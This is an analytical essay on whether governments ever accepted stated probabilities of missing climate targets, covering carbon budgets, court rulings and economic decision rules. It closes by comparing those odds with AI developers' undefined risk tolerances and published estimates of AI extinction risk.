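The path required global greenhouse gas emissions to peak in 2016, but they rose from 48 billion tonnes in 2007 to 58 billion in 2025. Under current policies, median projected warming by 2100 is about 2.5 to 2.7 °C, which clearly breaks the first condition. The chance of exceeding 4 °C is very roughly 1 to 4 percent, so the world is probably breaking the second condition too, though by much less than claims of one-in-three odds suggest.

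By 2020, the Committee was advising Britain to consider how it would cope with 4 °C. In *Why do we look at high warming levels*, Kathryn Brown, then the Committee's head of adaptation, explains that its assessments treat 2 °C as the minimum and 4 °C as "a likely upper range". She compares this to planning for any other risk. People buy smoke alarms without accepting a fire, and such planning is likewise not evidence that Britain had come to accept 4 °C.

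The British rule meets more of the conditions for acceptance than anything at the UN. An official body published the odds and gave advice that an elected parliament followed. But Parliament voted for an emissions cut, and the Act contains neither probability. Bassi and colleagues describe the interim advice behind the 80 percent target as aiming for a "low probability" of 4 °C, with no figure. Britain also produced less than 2 percent of the world's emissions, so it could not enforce the limit, and it could not consent to the remaining risk on behalf of people in Bangladesh or Palau.

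The 1 percent limit is also no longer central to British policy. In 2019, Parliament replaced the 80 percent target with net zero. Brown presents net zero as Britain's share of a global effort that would have a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. He gives no limit on the chance of 4 °C of warming.

### What happened when a target failed

Exceeding a risk tolerance is supposed to have consequences, such as closing an operating theatre after too many infections. But when it became too late to stay near 1.5 °C, UNEP changed the pathway it measures progress against.

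Each year, UNEP calculates the gap between the emissions countries have pledged and those on a pathway that meets the temperature goal. The old 1.5 °C pathway assumed emissions would start falling steeply in 2020, which they did not. The October 2026 report therefore introduces a "lowest possible" overshoot pathway, with cuts starting from 2025. According to the report's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the new pathway has a 66 percent chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5 °C or below by 2100.

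Even this pathway would be hard to follow. Global greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but countries' new pledges would reduce them by 11 to 15 percent. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, more than seven years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether they can.

The change of pathway makes the world look closer to its goal. If countries deliver their pledges, including those that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one, which implied peak warming of about 1.6 °C. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap does not indicate progress, because "the benchmark has worsened".

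The revision kept the 66 percent probability but raised the temperature attached to it. That temperature may rise again, since UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. If the odds stay the same only because the limit moves, they are a convention for describing whichever pathways remain and don't constrain anyone's emissions.

This is not a criticism of UNEP, which has no power to cut emissions. Measuring emissions against a pathway that no longer exists would mislead people. UNEP describes the new pathway as "still aligned" with the Paris Agreement, and there is a reasonable case for that. Comparing the pathway with the budgets of Forster and colleagues suggests very roughly an 85 to 95 percent chance of staying below 2 °C, so it might satisfy even the stricter reading of "well below". UNEP's separate "below 2 °C" pathway, which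 has a 66 percent chance of peaking at no more than 1.9 °C, probably would not satisfy that reading.

UNEP is not entitled to accept a risk on humanity's behalf, and it doesn't claim to have done so. Its director, Inger Andersen, insists that the goal is still 1.5 °C and that the world must now approach it "from above", Argus Media reports.

### What courts have said about budgets and risk

Courts can decide whether a government has exposed people to more risk than the law allows. Three important rulings since 2021 deal with climate targets, and none of them sets an acceptable probability of failure.

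Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to addressing this question in March 2021, when it ruled on complaints from young people and others about the country's climate law. The judges drew on work by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, which estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 as its share of a global budget with a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. The law would have let Germany use up most of this by 2030. The judges held that people would face such drastic cuts after 2030 that their basic freedoms would be at risk, and ordered lawmakers to plan further ahead. Parliament responded by moving the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

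The German judges considered the calculation too uncertain to treat the budget as an exact legal limit. They also held that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, since lawmakers must take account of reliable signs of possible serious or irreversible harm. The 67 percent figure came from the advisers, and the court did not examine whether a one-in-three chance of failure was acceptable.

In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, who argued that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its emission limits through a carbon budget or otherwise. The judgment includes estimates that, from 2020, Switzerland could emit 0.44 billion tonnes for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C,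 or 0.33 billion for an 83 percent chance. The court did not specify which probability Switzerland should use when setting its limits.

In a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, identified 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal that governments had agreed under the Paris Agreement. It also held that countries must act with stringent "due diligence", which means making a serious effort in proportion to the danger and their abilities. A government can meet or breach this duty whatever the temperature turns out to be. The opinion doesn't set a required probability of meeting the temperature goal.

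These rulings are evidence against treating weak climate policy as consent to its risks. In the German and Swiss cases, the judges found existing policy unlawful, and a state can hardly have validly accepted a risk on its citizens' behalf through a policy that violated their rights. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament disagreed, declaring in 2024 that the country was already doing enough to comply with the ruling, but they too did not say what chance of exceeding 1.5 °C they would accept.

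### Critics of coin-toss odds

Some critics think the odds themselves are scandalous. In *What Lies Beneath* (2018), the Australian climate analysts David Spratt and Ian Dunlop accused policymakers of planning for middling outcomes and neglecting the worst ones. They think a carbon budget with a one-in-three or one-in-two chance of failure can't be relied on to protect a civilisation.

The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who founded the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wrote the foreword. He argued that calculating probabilities makes little sense in the most critical cases, because the present situation has no close historical parallel, and that researchers should instead look for disasters that are possible given what they know about the Earth system. Schellnhuber chaired the German Advisory Council on Global Change when it recommended the two-in-three budget in 2009,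 but he did not regard those odds as a measure of safety.

Simon Sharpe, a former British diplomat, argues in *Five Times Faster* (2023) that climate scientists have mostly tried to predict what is likely to happen, whereas a risk assessment should start from what people most want to avoid. For example, researchers could pick a level of heat that people can't survive outdoors, or a crop failure too large for food markets to absorb, and then estimate how its probability grows over time. A carbon budget instead starts from a temperature limit that governments have already negotiated.

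Britain's actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, reached a similar view. In *Planetary Solvency* (2025), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and researchers at the University of Exeter proposed assessing the natural systems that society depends on the way regulators assess financial firms. British and European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the next year. The actuaries want policymakers to set explicit limits on climate and nature risk and to check every year whether the world is within them. They would not need to propose this if governments had already set such limits.

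A common reply to these critics is that they mistake a target for a safety standard. An aviation regulator can ground a plane until it is safe, but nobody can halt the world economy while engineers replace its energy supply. Governments chose 2 °C as a compromise between the damage from warming, the cost of avoiding it and what enough countries would sign. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti et al., 2016) makes the related point that no scientific assessment had clearly defended 2 °C as safe.

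The reply defends the climate negotiators well, but it undermines using their target as a benchmark for AI. If 2 °C with two-in-three odds was never a safety standard, an AI developer can't cite it as the one society applies to global risks. The critics' complaint also undermines the developer's argument, since it shows that informed people have publicly rejected these odds for years.

Even in a compromise, governments could have looked at the cost of better odds and decided that the remaining risk was worth bearing. Some economists argue that governments should keep a standing risk of this kind. But showing that they accepted the risk would require a decision in which they compared the options, and the cases above offer only parts of one.

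| Case | Were the odds stated? | Did an entitled body choose them? | Did those exposed know? | Did the body reaffirm them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durban decision, 2011 | Only as "likely" | Governments used them to measure a shortfall | The text was public, but the meaning of "likely" was technical | Not in the Paris Agreement |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No | No | There were none to know | Only the temperatures |
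| British rule, 2008 | Yes, including the tail | Advisers chose them, and Parliament adopted the resulting cut | In Britain they could, but people abroad had no say | The later net-zero target rests on different odds |
| UNEP pathway, 2026 | Yes | No | The report is public | Too early to tell |

### From bearing a risk to accepting it

Someone could reject this test as too formal and judge governments by their conduct instead. The American engineer Chauncey Starr gave the classic version of this argument in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society finds a roughly acceptable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, we can infer from accident statistics how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

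Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary exposure, such as living near a power station. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

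Even on Starr's terms, climate change is a poor precedent for tolerating large risks. Most people can't opt out of it, and he found far less tolerance for involuntary risks than for voluntary ones. His assumption that people settle on acceptable risks through trial and error also fails here. People can respond to daily road deaths with seat belts and speed limits, but nobody has lived in a world 4 °C warmer and used that experience to decide whether to return to a cooler one.

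The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged the inference itself in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power, rather than deducing people's preferences from accident statistics. The participants rated the risks and benefits of each and said how safe it should be. They generally thought that existing risks were too high, although by Starr's reasoning society had accepted them.

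The sample was small, and it was unrepresentative because many participants belonged to the same civic organisation. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. People may bear a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford the alternative or lack the power to change it, and accident statistics look the same in all these cases.

The evidence on climate change is similar. In a 2024 survey for the UN Development Programme of more than 70,000 people in 77 countries, 80 percent wanted their governments to take stronger action. Saying so commits respondents to nothing, and voters who say this have also punished politicians for raising fuel taxes. Their behaviour suggests that they will accept some climate risk to avoid costs. It can't show that they would accept a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2 °C, let alone a particular chance of catastrophe, because nobody has offered them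 that choice.

So people have borne most of the climate odds without accepting them. The British limit of 1 percent is the main partial exception, and it is much stricter than the two-in-three convention.

Fischhoff and colleagues later added, in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), that strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 5 percent chance of death would refuse it if a safer one were available at the same price, so agreeing doesn't show that the patient finds a 5 percent risk acceptable in general. Even a government that had knowingly chosen a carbon budget with a 67 percent chance of meeting its temperature target would have accepted the risk of missing it only in comparison with the alternatives, including paying more for better odds.

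## Weighing the odds against the cost of improving them

Whether a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C is reckless or sensible depends on how many more tonnes of CO2 emissions would have to be cut to improve the odds, and how much that would cost.

### The price of a higher probability

Rogelj, McCollum and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic cost estimates for climate change mitigation*, estimated how the chance of keeping warming below 2 °C rises with a global carbon price, a charge on every tonne of greenhouse gas emitted. They built more than 700 scenarios of future energy use and emissions, then ran each one 600 times through the climate model MAGICC with different assumptions about how the climate responds. They took the share of each scenario's runs that stayed below 2 °C all century as its chance of success.

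With almost no carbon price, the chance of meeting the climate target was below 1 percent. A price of about $20 a tonne raised it to about 50 percent, and a price above $40 raised it to more than 66 percent. Between $40 and $1,000 it levelled off at around 70 percent, because people were already using nearly every measure that could cut emissions quickly, and the additional cuts came too late in the century to lower peak warming. Prices of $20 to $40 corresponded to a total cost of 0.8 to 1.3 percent of world output up to 2100, before counting any benefit from avoided climate damage. Reducing the chance of failure from one in two to one in three therefore cost about half a percent of output.

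These odds depended heavily on energy use. If energy demand in 2050 was 25 percent lower than expected, a price of $40 gave a chance above 80 percent, and $10 to $15 was enough for 66 percent. If demand was 20 percent higher than expected, a 66 percent chance required more than $150 and might have been impossible. It was also impossible at any price if CO2 could not be captured and stored underground.

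Delay mattered most. Under the central assumptions, a 66 percent chance of staying below 2 °C required immediate action by all countries. The world could wait until 2020 and still have that chance, or until 2030 and have a 50 percent chance, only if energy demand was low. Countries never introduced the global price, yet UNEP's 2026 report still includes a pathway with a 66 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. The 2013 results therefore seem too pessimistic about delay, perhaps partly because clean energy became much cheaper than in the model.

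*Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) gives a later estimate. It combines a climate model with DICE, a widely used model of the economy, to find the best single plan across 600 equally likely versions of the climate. Prices are in 2015 dollars.

| Goal | Carbon price in 2030 | Net-zero CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of staying below 2 °C | $112 | 2111 |
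| 95% chance of staying below 2 °C | $241 | 2059 |
| 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C | $395 | 2082 |
| 95% chance of staying below 1.5 °C | not achievable | – |
| Lowest total of costs and damage | $425 | 2041 |

Reducing the chance of exceeding 2 °C from one in two to one in twenty roughly doubles the carbon price, with no plateau at 70 percent. The 2013 prices rise by 5 percent a year from 2012, so they are not directly comparable with the newer ones. By 2030, the original $20 and $40 would be about $50 and $100, so the newer estimate for even odds is about twice the older one.

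The newer prices are probably still too low for today, because the model's plan starts in 2015 and so includes about a decade of cuts that countries did not make. Gasser and colleagues also warn that what counts as achievable depends on simple assumptions about how fast emissions can fall.

### Three rules for choosing the odds

Estimates of what better odds cost are not enough to decide how much to spend on them. Economists have proposed several rules for making that decision. To state the rules in simplified form, let *C* be the cost of a plan for cutting emissions and *T* the resulting peak warming, which is uncertain.

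Cost-benefit analysis adds the damage from warming, *D*(*T*), to the cost of the plan:

Minimise *C* + expected *D*(*T*)

A government following this rule keeps cutting emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would cause on average. It does not choose the chance of staying below 2 °C in advance. In the model used by Gasser and colleagues, the best plan holds peak warming to about 1.5 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 1.7 °C, so it is stricter than a target of a 95 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, also found economic support for strict warming limits once they included the risk of high damage. But cost-benefit studies have recommended almost everything from very little action for decades to the greatest possible cuts, as the climate economist Hermann Held notes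 in *Cost Risk Analysis* (2020). They disagree because nobody has reliable estimates of the damage in a much hotter world.

A chance constraint avoids estimating damage by fixing the odds in advance:

Minimise *C*, subject to P(*T* ≤ 2 °C) ≥ 0.66

Cost-risk analysis, which Held and colleagues developed, puts a price on exceeding the limit instead:

Minimise *C* + *β* × expected *R*(*T*)

Here *R*(*T*) is zero up to 2 °C and then rises by one for every further degree, and *β* is the weight given to each degree of exceedance. The full version adds up exceedance over time and discounts later years. Held sets *β* so that the best plan on present knowledge has a 66 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. Cost-risk analysis and the chance constraint therefore recommend nearly the same investments for the next few decades. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off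 based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports the same result for an updated model. The two methods' recommendations differ when scientists learn something new.

### Why a chance constraint can make knowledge harmful

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that climate sensitivity is low and a 30 percent chance that it is high, and a government can choose between three plans. The numbers are invented.

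| Plan | Cost (% of output) | Exceedance if sensitivity is low | Exceedance if sensitivity is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Moderate cuts | 1 | none | 1 °C |
| Deep cuts | 5 | none | none |

If the government has to decide before knowing the sensitivity, moderate cuts have a 70 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. That satisfies the 66 percent constraint at a cost of 1 percent of output.

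Now suppose that scientists discover the true sensitivity first. If it is low, moderate cuts are still enough. If it is high, moderate cuts are certain to fail, and only deep cuts satisfy the constraint. The expected cost is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 percent of output

The discovery would more than double the expected cost, so a government that followed the rule strictly would pay up to 1.2 percent of output to prevent it. This is perverse, because the discovery would also raise the chance of staying below 2 °C from 70 to 100 percent. The rule includes the cost of the deeper cuts but not the value of the better odds.

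The constraint can also become impossible to meet. If we learn that climate sensitivity is so high that warming would exceed 2 °C even with deep emissions cuts, no plan complies, and the rule can't rank the plans that remain. Held considers this a real prospect, since nobody can rule out a sensitivity too high for any temperature target to be met.

One could instead require a 66 percent chance of meeting the target on average across everything scientists might discover. The cheapest plan would then be moderate cuts if climate sensitivity is low and no cuts if it is high. This gives a 70 percent chance overall and costs only 0.7 percent of output. But it means abandoning climate policy if scientists learn that the climate is especially dangerous.

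Cost-risk analysis avoids both problems. Let *β* be 6, so that one degree of exceedance counts as much as losing 6 percent of output. Before the discovery, moderate cuts score 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8, compared with 5 for deep cuts and 7.8 for no cuts, so the government chooses moderate cuts as before. After the discovery, it chooses moderate cuts if sensitivity is low, for a score of 1, and deep cuts if it is high, for a score of 5. The average is again 2.2, but this is now an improvement on the 2.8 from before the discovery, so the discovery is worth 0.6 percent of output.

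Learning more can't do harm under this rule, because the government can always keep its original plan. The rule also works when the limit can't be met. If deep cuts left warming 0.2 °C above the limit at high sensitivity, they would score 6.2, which beats the 7 for moderate cuts.

The defect of the chance constraint matters only if scientists learn quickly enough to change policy. Gasser and colleagues assume they won't, because estimates of climate sensitivity have improved little over six IPCC assessments. That understates recent progress, since the IPCC's likely range halved in width between 2013 and 2021. Held reports an estimate that perfect knowledge of the climate's response would reduce the cost of cutting emissions by a third on average.

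### What cost-risk analysis has to assume

Held derives the price *β* from the "likely" chance in UN decisions, read as 66 percent. No government defended that figure as the right level of safety. Cost-risk analysis makes the convention consistent, but it can't provide independent support for the figure because *β* already depends on it.

The shape of the penalty is another assumption. If the penalty were the same for any exceedance, a government bound to miss the limit would save money by giving up on cuts. Held therefore requires a penalty that rises at least in proportion to the exceedance, and by default uses one that rises exactly in proportion. With a 2 °C limit, this makes 4 °C only twice as bad as 3 °C, which is far too mild if the extra degree could bring down governments or cause mass famine.

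With a fixed price on risk, the odds can also get worse. In research that Held summarises, delaying climate policy until 2050 could make climate risk three to four times as large, while spending on emission cuts falls. Under a chance constraint, delay would instead make the cuts more expensive. A government that faithfully followed cost-risk analysis could therefore end up with much worse odds than the 66 percent it started from.

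To separate the damage economists can estimate from the rest, Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz recently added estimated losses in farming, labour productivity and health to a cost-risk model. According to the University of Hamburg, these losses account for 58 percent of the risk implied by a 2 °C target with 65 percent odds. The other 42 percent would then be harm that their estimates leave out, which could include catastrophe. This is one model's result, but it suggests that much of the 2 °C target is precaution against damage that nobody has managed to price.

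### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis works only if expected damage is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that it might not be, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The proof starts from the common assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. In the standard formula, its value is

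*C*^(−*η*)

where *C* is now consumption as a fraction of today's level and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved and 100 times as much to people who have lost nine-tenths of it. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman then writes future consumption as e^*y*, so that a collapse corresponds to a large negative *y*. What people should pay today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is proportional to

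expected value of e^(−*ηy*)

If *y* follows a bell curve of known width, this is finite, because the probability of an extreme collapse shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows.

But nobody knows the width, which in the climate case reflects how strongly the planet amplifies warming. Scientists have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, *n*. Averaging over all the bell curves that fit those observations produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability density falls only as a power of *y*:

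|*y*|^−(*n* + *k*)

where *k* represents prior knowledge. Suppose *n* + *k* is 10 and *η* is 2. Going from *y* = −20 to *y* = −40 reduces the probability density by a factor of about 1,000, but multiplies the value of an extra unit by more than 10¹⁷. Each step into the tail therefore adds more than the last, and the total is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them solves the problem.

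To show that such tails might matter in practice, Weitzman suggested a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He stressed that these estimates were very crude, and they now look much too high. He started from a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, then allowed for carbon escaping from soils and permafrost, which raised the threshold to 11.5 °C. Applying the same correction to the IPCC's current upper limit of 5 °C gives only about 7 °C. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers.

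Weitzman proposed capping the possible loss at a very large but finite value for civilisation, much as economists place a value on a statistical life, rather than concluding that people should spend everything they have on climate policy. The cap makes the result finite, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

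### Replies to the theorem

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) recounts an objection from William Nordhaus, the economist who created DICE, that the theorem doesn't include a policy to choose. It gives the value of the first tiny addition to future consumption. A starving person might value the first mouthful of food without limit, but not the hundredth. Similarly, even if the first addition is infinitely valuable, this shows only that people should save more than a tiny amount.

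Millner answers that this assumes people can put something safely aside for the future. Cutting emissions doesn't guarantee anyone future consumption, since it only makes bad outcomes less likely. He therefore considers a world in which the probability density of extreme warming falls as *T*^(−*g*) and consumption falls as *T*^(−*γ*). Expected loss is finite only if

*g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1)

In the DICE damage formula, *γ* is 2. Under Roe and Baker's explanation of climate sensitivity, in which feedbacks follow a bell curve, *g* is also 2. The loss is then finite only if *η* is below 1.5. With a steeper damage formula that Weitzman proposed, *η* would have to be below 1.15. Climate economists commonly use values of *η* between 1 and 2, so ordinary assumptions can make the loss either finite or infinite.

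Emission cuts might thin the tail and so increase *g*. If enough spending makes the loss finite, the theorem sets that amount as a minimum for climate policy. If no amount does, the calculation gives no reason to spend less than everything.

The value of *g* is also sensitive to the assumed distribution of feedbacks. Held points out that the bell curve for feedbacks includes values at which the planet would warm without end, which can't describe a climate that has been stable. If the probability falls smoothly to zero before reaching those values, *g* rises to 3. With the DICE damage formula, the loss is then finite for any *η* below 2.

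In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck challenged the assumption that an extra unit of consumption can be worth an unlimited amount. He proposed an upper limit, which makes the expected value finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may give more probability to outcomes that are severe but not extreme. The arithmetic above supports Pindyck. At *y* = −20, people would consume about two billionths of what they do today, so the infinite expected value comes from outcomes in which everyone would already be dead.

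Millner agrees that this is the objection that succeeds, and shows that a different formula for the value of consumption gives finite results. But using that formula requires someone to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Asking the public might not settle it. Millner shows that even if every individual sets a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk can make the total for society unlimited.

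Millner also criticises the standard approach for judging outcomes by average wellbeing. By that measure, a disaster that killed half of humanity but left the survivors as well off as before would count as no loss. He prefers to add up how far each person's wellbeing exceeds a minimum level, which counts the deaths but keeps catastrophes from dominating the calculation.

The theorem can affect cost-risk analysis too. With *g* at 2, even Held's mild penalty makes the expected benefit of cutting another tonne infinite. He prefers to stop increasing the penalty at about 5 °C of warming, which is beyond anything in human experience. That keeps the calculation finite but treats 8 °C as no worse than 5 °C.

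### How much risk of catastrophe each rule would leave

Under cost-benefit analysis, a government should tolerate a risk if removing it would cost more than the expected harm. Suppose a programme would reduce the chance of civilisational collapse by half a percentage point. Its value depends on how much weight collapse is given, and climate science can't determine the right weight. If collapse counts as the loss of all economic output, and risk aversion is ignored, the programme is worth up to 0.5 percent of output. If collapse counts as ten times worse, because of the deaths and the generations who would never live, the programme is worth up to 5 percent.

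Requiring a 66 percent chance of meeting a temperature target lets a government accept a 34 percent chance of missing it, even when improving the odds would cost little. The requirement also counts 2.1 °C and 6 °C of warming as the same failure, so it sets no separate limit on the chance of catastrophe. Britain's rule that the chance of 4 °C must be less than 1 percent comes closer to setting one, but it could become impossible to meet if climate sensitivity turned out to be high.

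Cost-risk analysis accounts for how far warming exceeds the target, but the remaining risk grows when emission cuts become more expensive or start later. Held's cap at 5 °C also removes any reason to spend more on preventing the most extreme warming.

Only the dismal theorem in its original form would rule out accepting any risk that money could reduce. It can't serve as a general rule, because pandemics and nuclear war may have fat tails too, and no society can spend everything it has on each of them. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that preventing all of several catastrophes may not be worthwhile, even when preventing any one of them alone would be.

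Leaving some chance of a climate catastrophe is therefore not reckless in itself. The chance that remains under current policies is harder to defend, because some cost-benefit studies find that reducing it would be well worth the cost. Gasser and colleagues estimate that the best carbon price for 2030 is $425 a tonne, but most of the world's emissions still have no carbon price. If their estimate is even roughly right, governments are leaving much more risk than the cost of reducing it would justify.

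## Setting the climate odds beside AI risk

AI developers mostly have not published the highest risk they would take. If they had, anyone could convert it to the same units as a climate limit and compare the two. Without those figures, the comparison has to use forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### How much risk developers say they will take

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on the documents describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. The 65 criteria came from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

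The companies scored poorly overall, with a median of 18 percent and a high of 34 percent, for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. It would have scored only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance.

Most developers still define their thresholds by what a model can do, which leaves any risk tolerance implicit, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company deploy a highly capable model once the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

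In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This is progress, but an estimate becomes a tolerance only when somebody sets a limit on it. OpenAI's approach is still based on the older framework, which states its standard in words.

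The new laws don't supply the missing number either. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. The European code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on what that is.

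Researchers who want a numerical limit on AI risk therefore take one from another field, such as the British limit for nuclear plants, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

### How likely insiders think a catastrophe is

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

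Other prominent figures in the field have given estimates comparable to his. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes well short of extinction.

Estimates of AI risk are judgements, and some forecasters expect far less danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.38 percent from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. That estimate dates from 2022, before the rapid progress of the past few years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of the average forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

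### Converting the odds to the same units

Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, so the closest climate figure is Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from climate change. The match is imperfect because Ord's estimate also covers permanent collapse. A carbon budget's 33 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C is the wrong comparison because it is the probability of a different event.

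Next comes the period. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred. To convert a probability *P* over *n* years into a constant yearly chance, use

Yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

A 10 percent risk of extinction from AI over ten years is equivalent to 1.05 percent a year. A 1 in 1,000 risk of existential catastrophe from climate change over a century is equivalent to about 1 in 100,000 a year. On these figures, the annual risk from AI is roughly a thousand times the annual risk from climate change.

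Estimates of AI risk, like climate estimates, depend on the policy they assume. Axios reports Hubinger's estimate without any condition, so it is best read as a forecast for the path the world is on. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a conditional forecast. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and most people could then die.

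The gap between the two kinds of estimate can be large. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities: that people build AI able to do all economically valuable work (*p*₁), that it takes over major decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that an initially well-aligned system can't correct its goals later (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

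If each probability is one-half, the overall risk is 19 percent. But that figure includes a 50 percent chance that nobody builds such AI, so the risk if people do build it is 38 percent. A government deciding whether to allow the technology should use the higher figure.

The table puts the climate and AI odds side by side.

| Event | Published odds | Policy assumed | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
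| Human extinction from AI (Hubinger) | more than 10% in 10 years | none stated | more than 1 in 95 |
| Human extinction from AI (superforecasters) | 0.38% by 2100 | none stated | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change (Ord) | 0.1% in 100 years | allows for people's likely efforts to reduce it | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Warming above 4 °C (British limit of 2008) | less than 1% by 2100 | global emissions peak in 2016 | less than 1 in 9,000 |
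| Warming above 4 °C (rough estimate) | 1–4% by 2100 | current policies | 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 1,800 |
| Warming above 2 °C (67% carbon budget) | 33% over about 75 years | emissions stop when the budget runs out | about 1 in 190 |

The thousandfold gap depends on which AI forecast one believes. With the superforecasters' figure, AI is only about five times as dangerous per year as climate change. Ord put the existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over the same century, a hundred times his climate figure. His two estimates are the most directly comparable, because he judged both risks by the same definition and over the same period.

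Yearly averages also obscure how risk changes over time. Climate risk will mostly arise later in the century, after more warming, so the risk in the next decade is below the average. AI risk might be concentrated in the years when people first build superintelligent systems. If AI posed a 10 percent risk over ten years and none afterward, the total for the century would be 10 percent, a hundred times Ord's climate estimate. If the risk continued at the same rate, the total would be about 65 percent. Yearly figures are useful for finding mismatched units, but they don't imply that the risk is constant.

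### From 33 percent for the climate to 33 percent for AI

These conversions are meant to prevent people from reasoning that the world has accepted a 33 percent chance of missing a climate target, so a 33 percent chance of AI catastrophe must be tolerable too.

If "catastrophe" means extinction within a decade, a 33 percent chance of it is about 4 percent a year, or 4,000 times the rate implied by Ord's climate estimate. Most of the error comes from treating a 33 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C as a 33 percent chance of extinction, which alone inflates the risk more than 300-fold. Assigning a century's risk to a single decade multiplies the annual rate by another ten, and compounding accounts for the rest.

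The shortcut also assumes that someone accepted the 33 percent, but governments never chose it as a level of safety. The British limit on 4 °C is closer to an official tolerance. The same yearly rate for AI would allow about a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per decade. Hubinger's estimate is roughly a hundred times that, and it is for a much worse outcome than 4 °C of warming.

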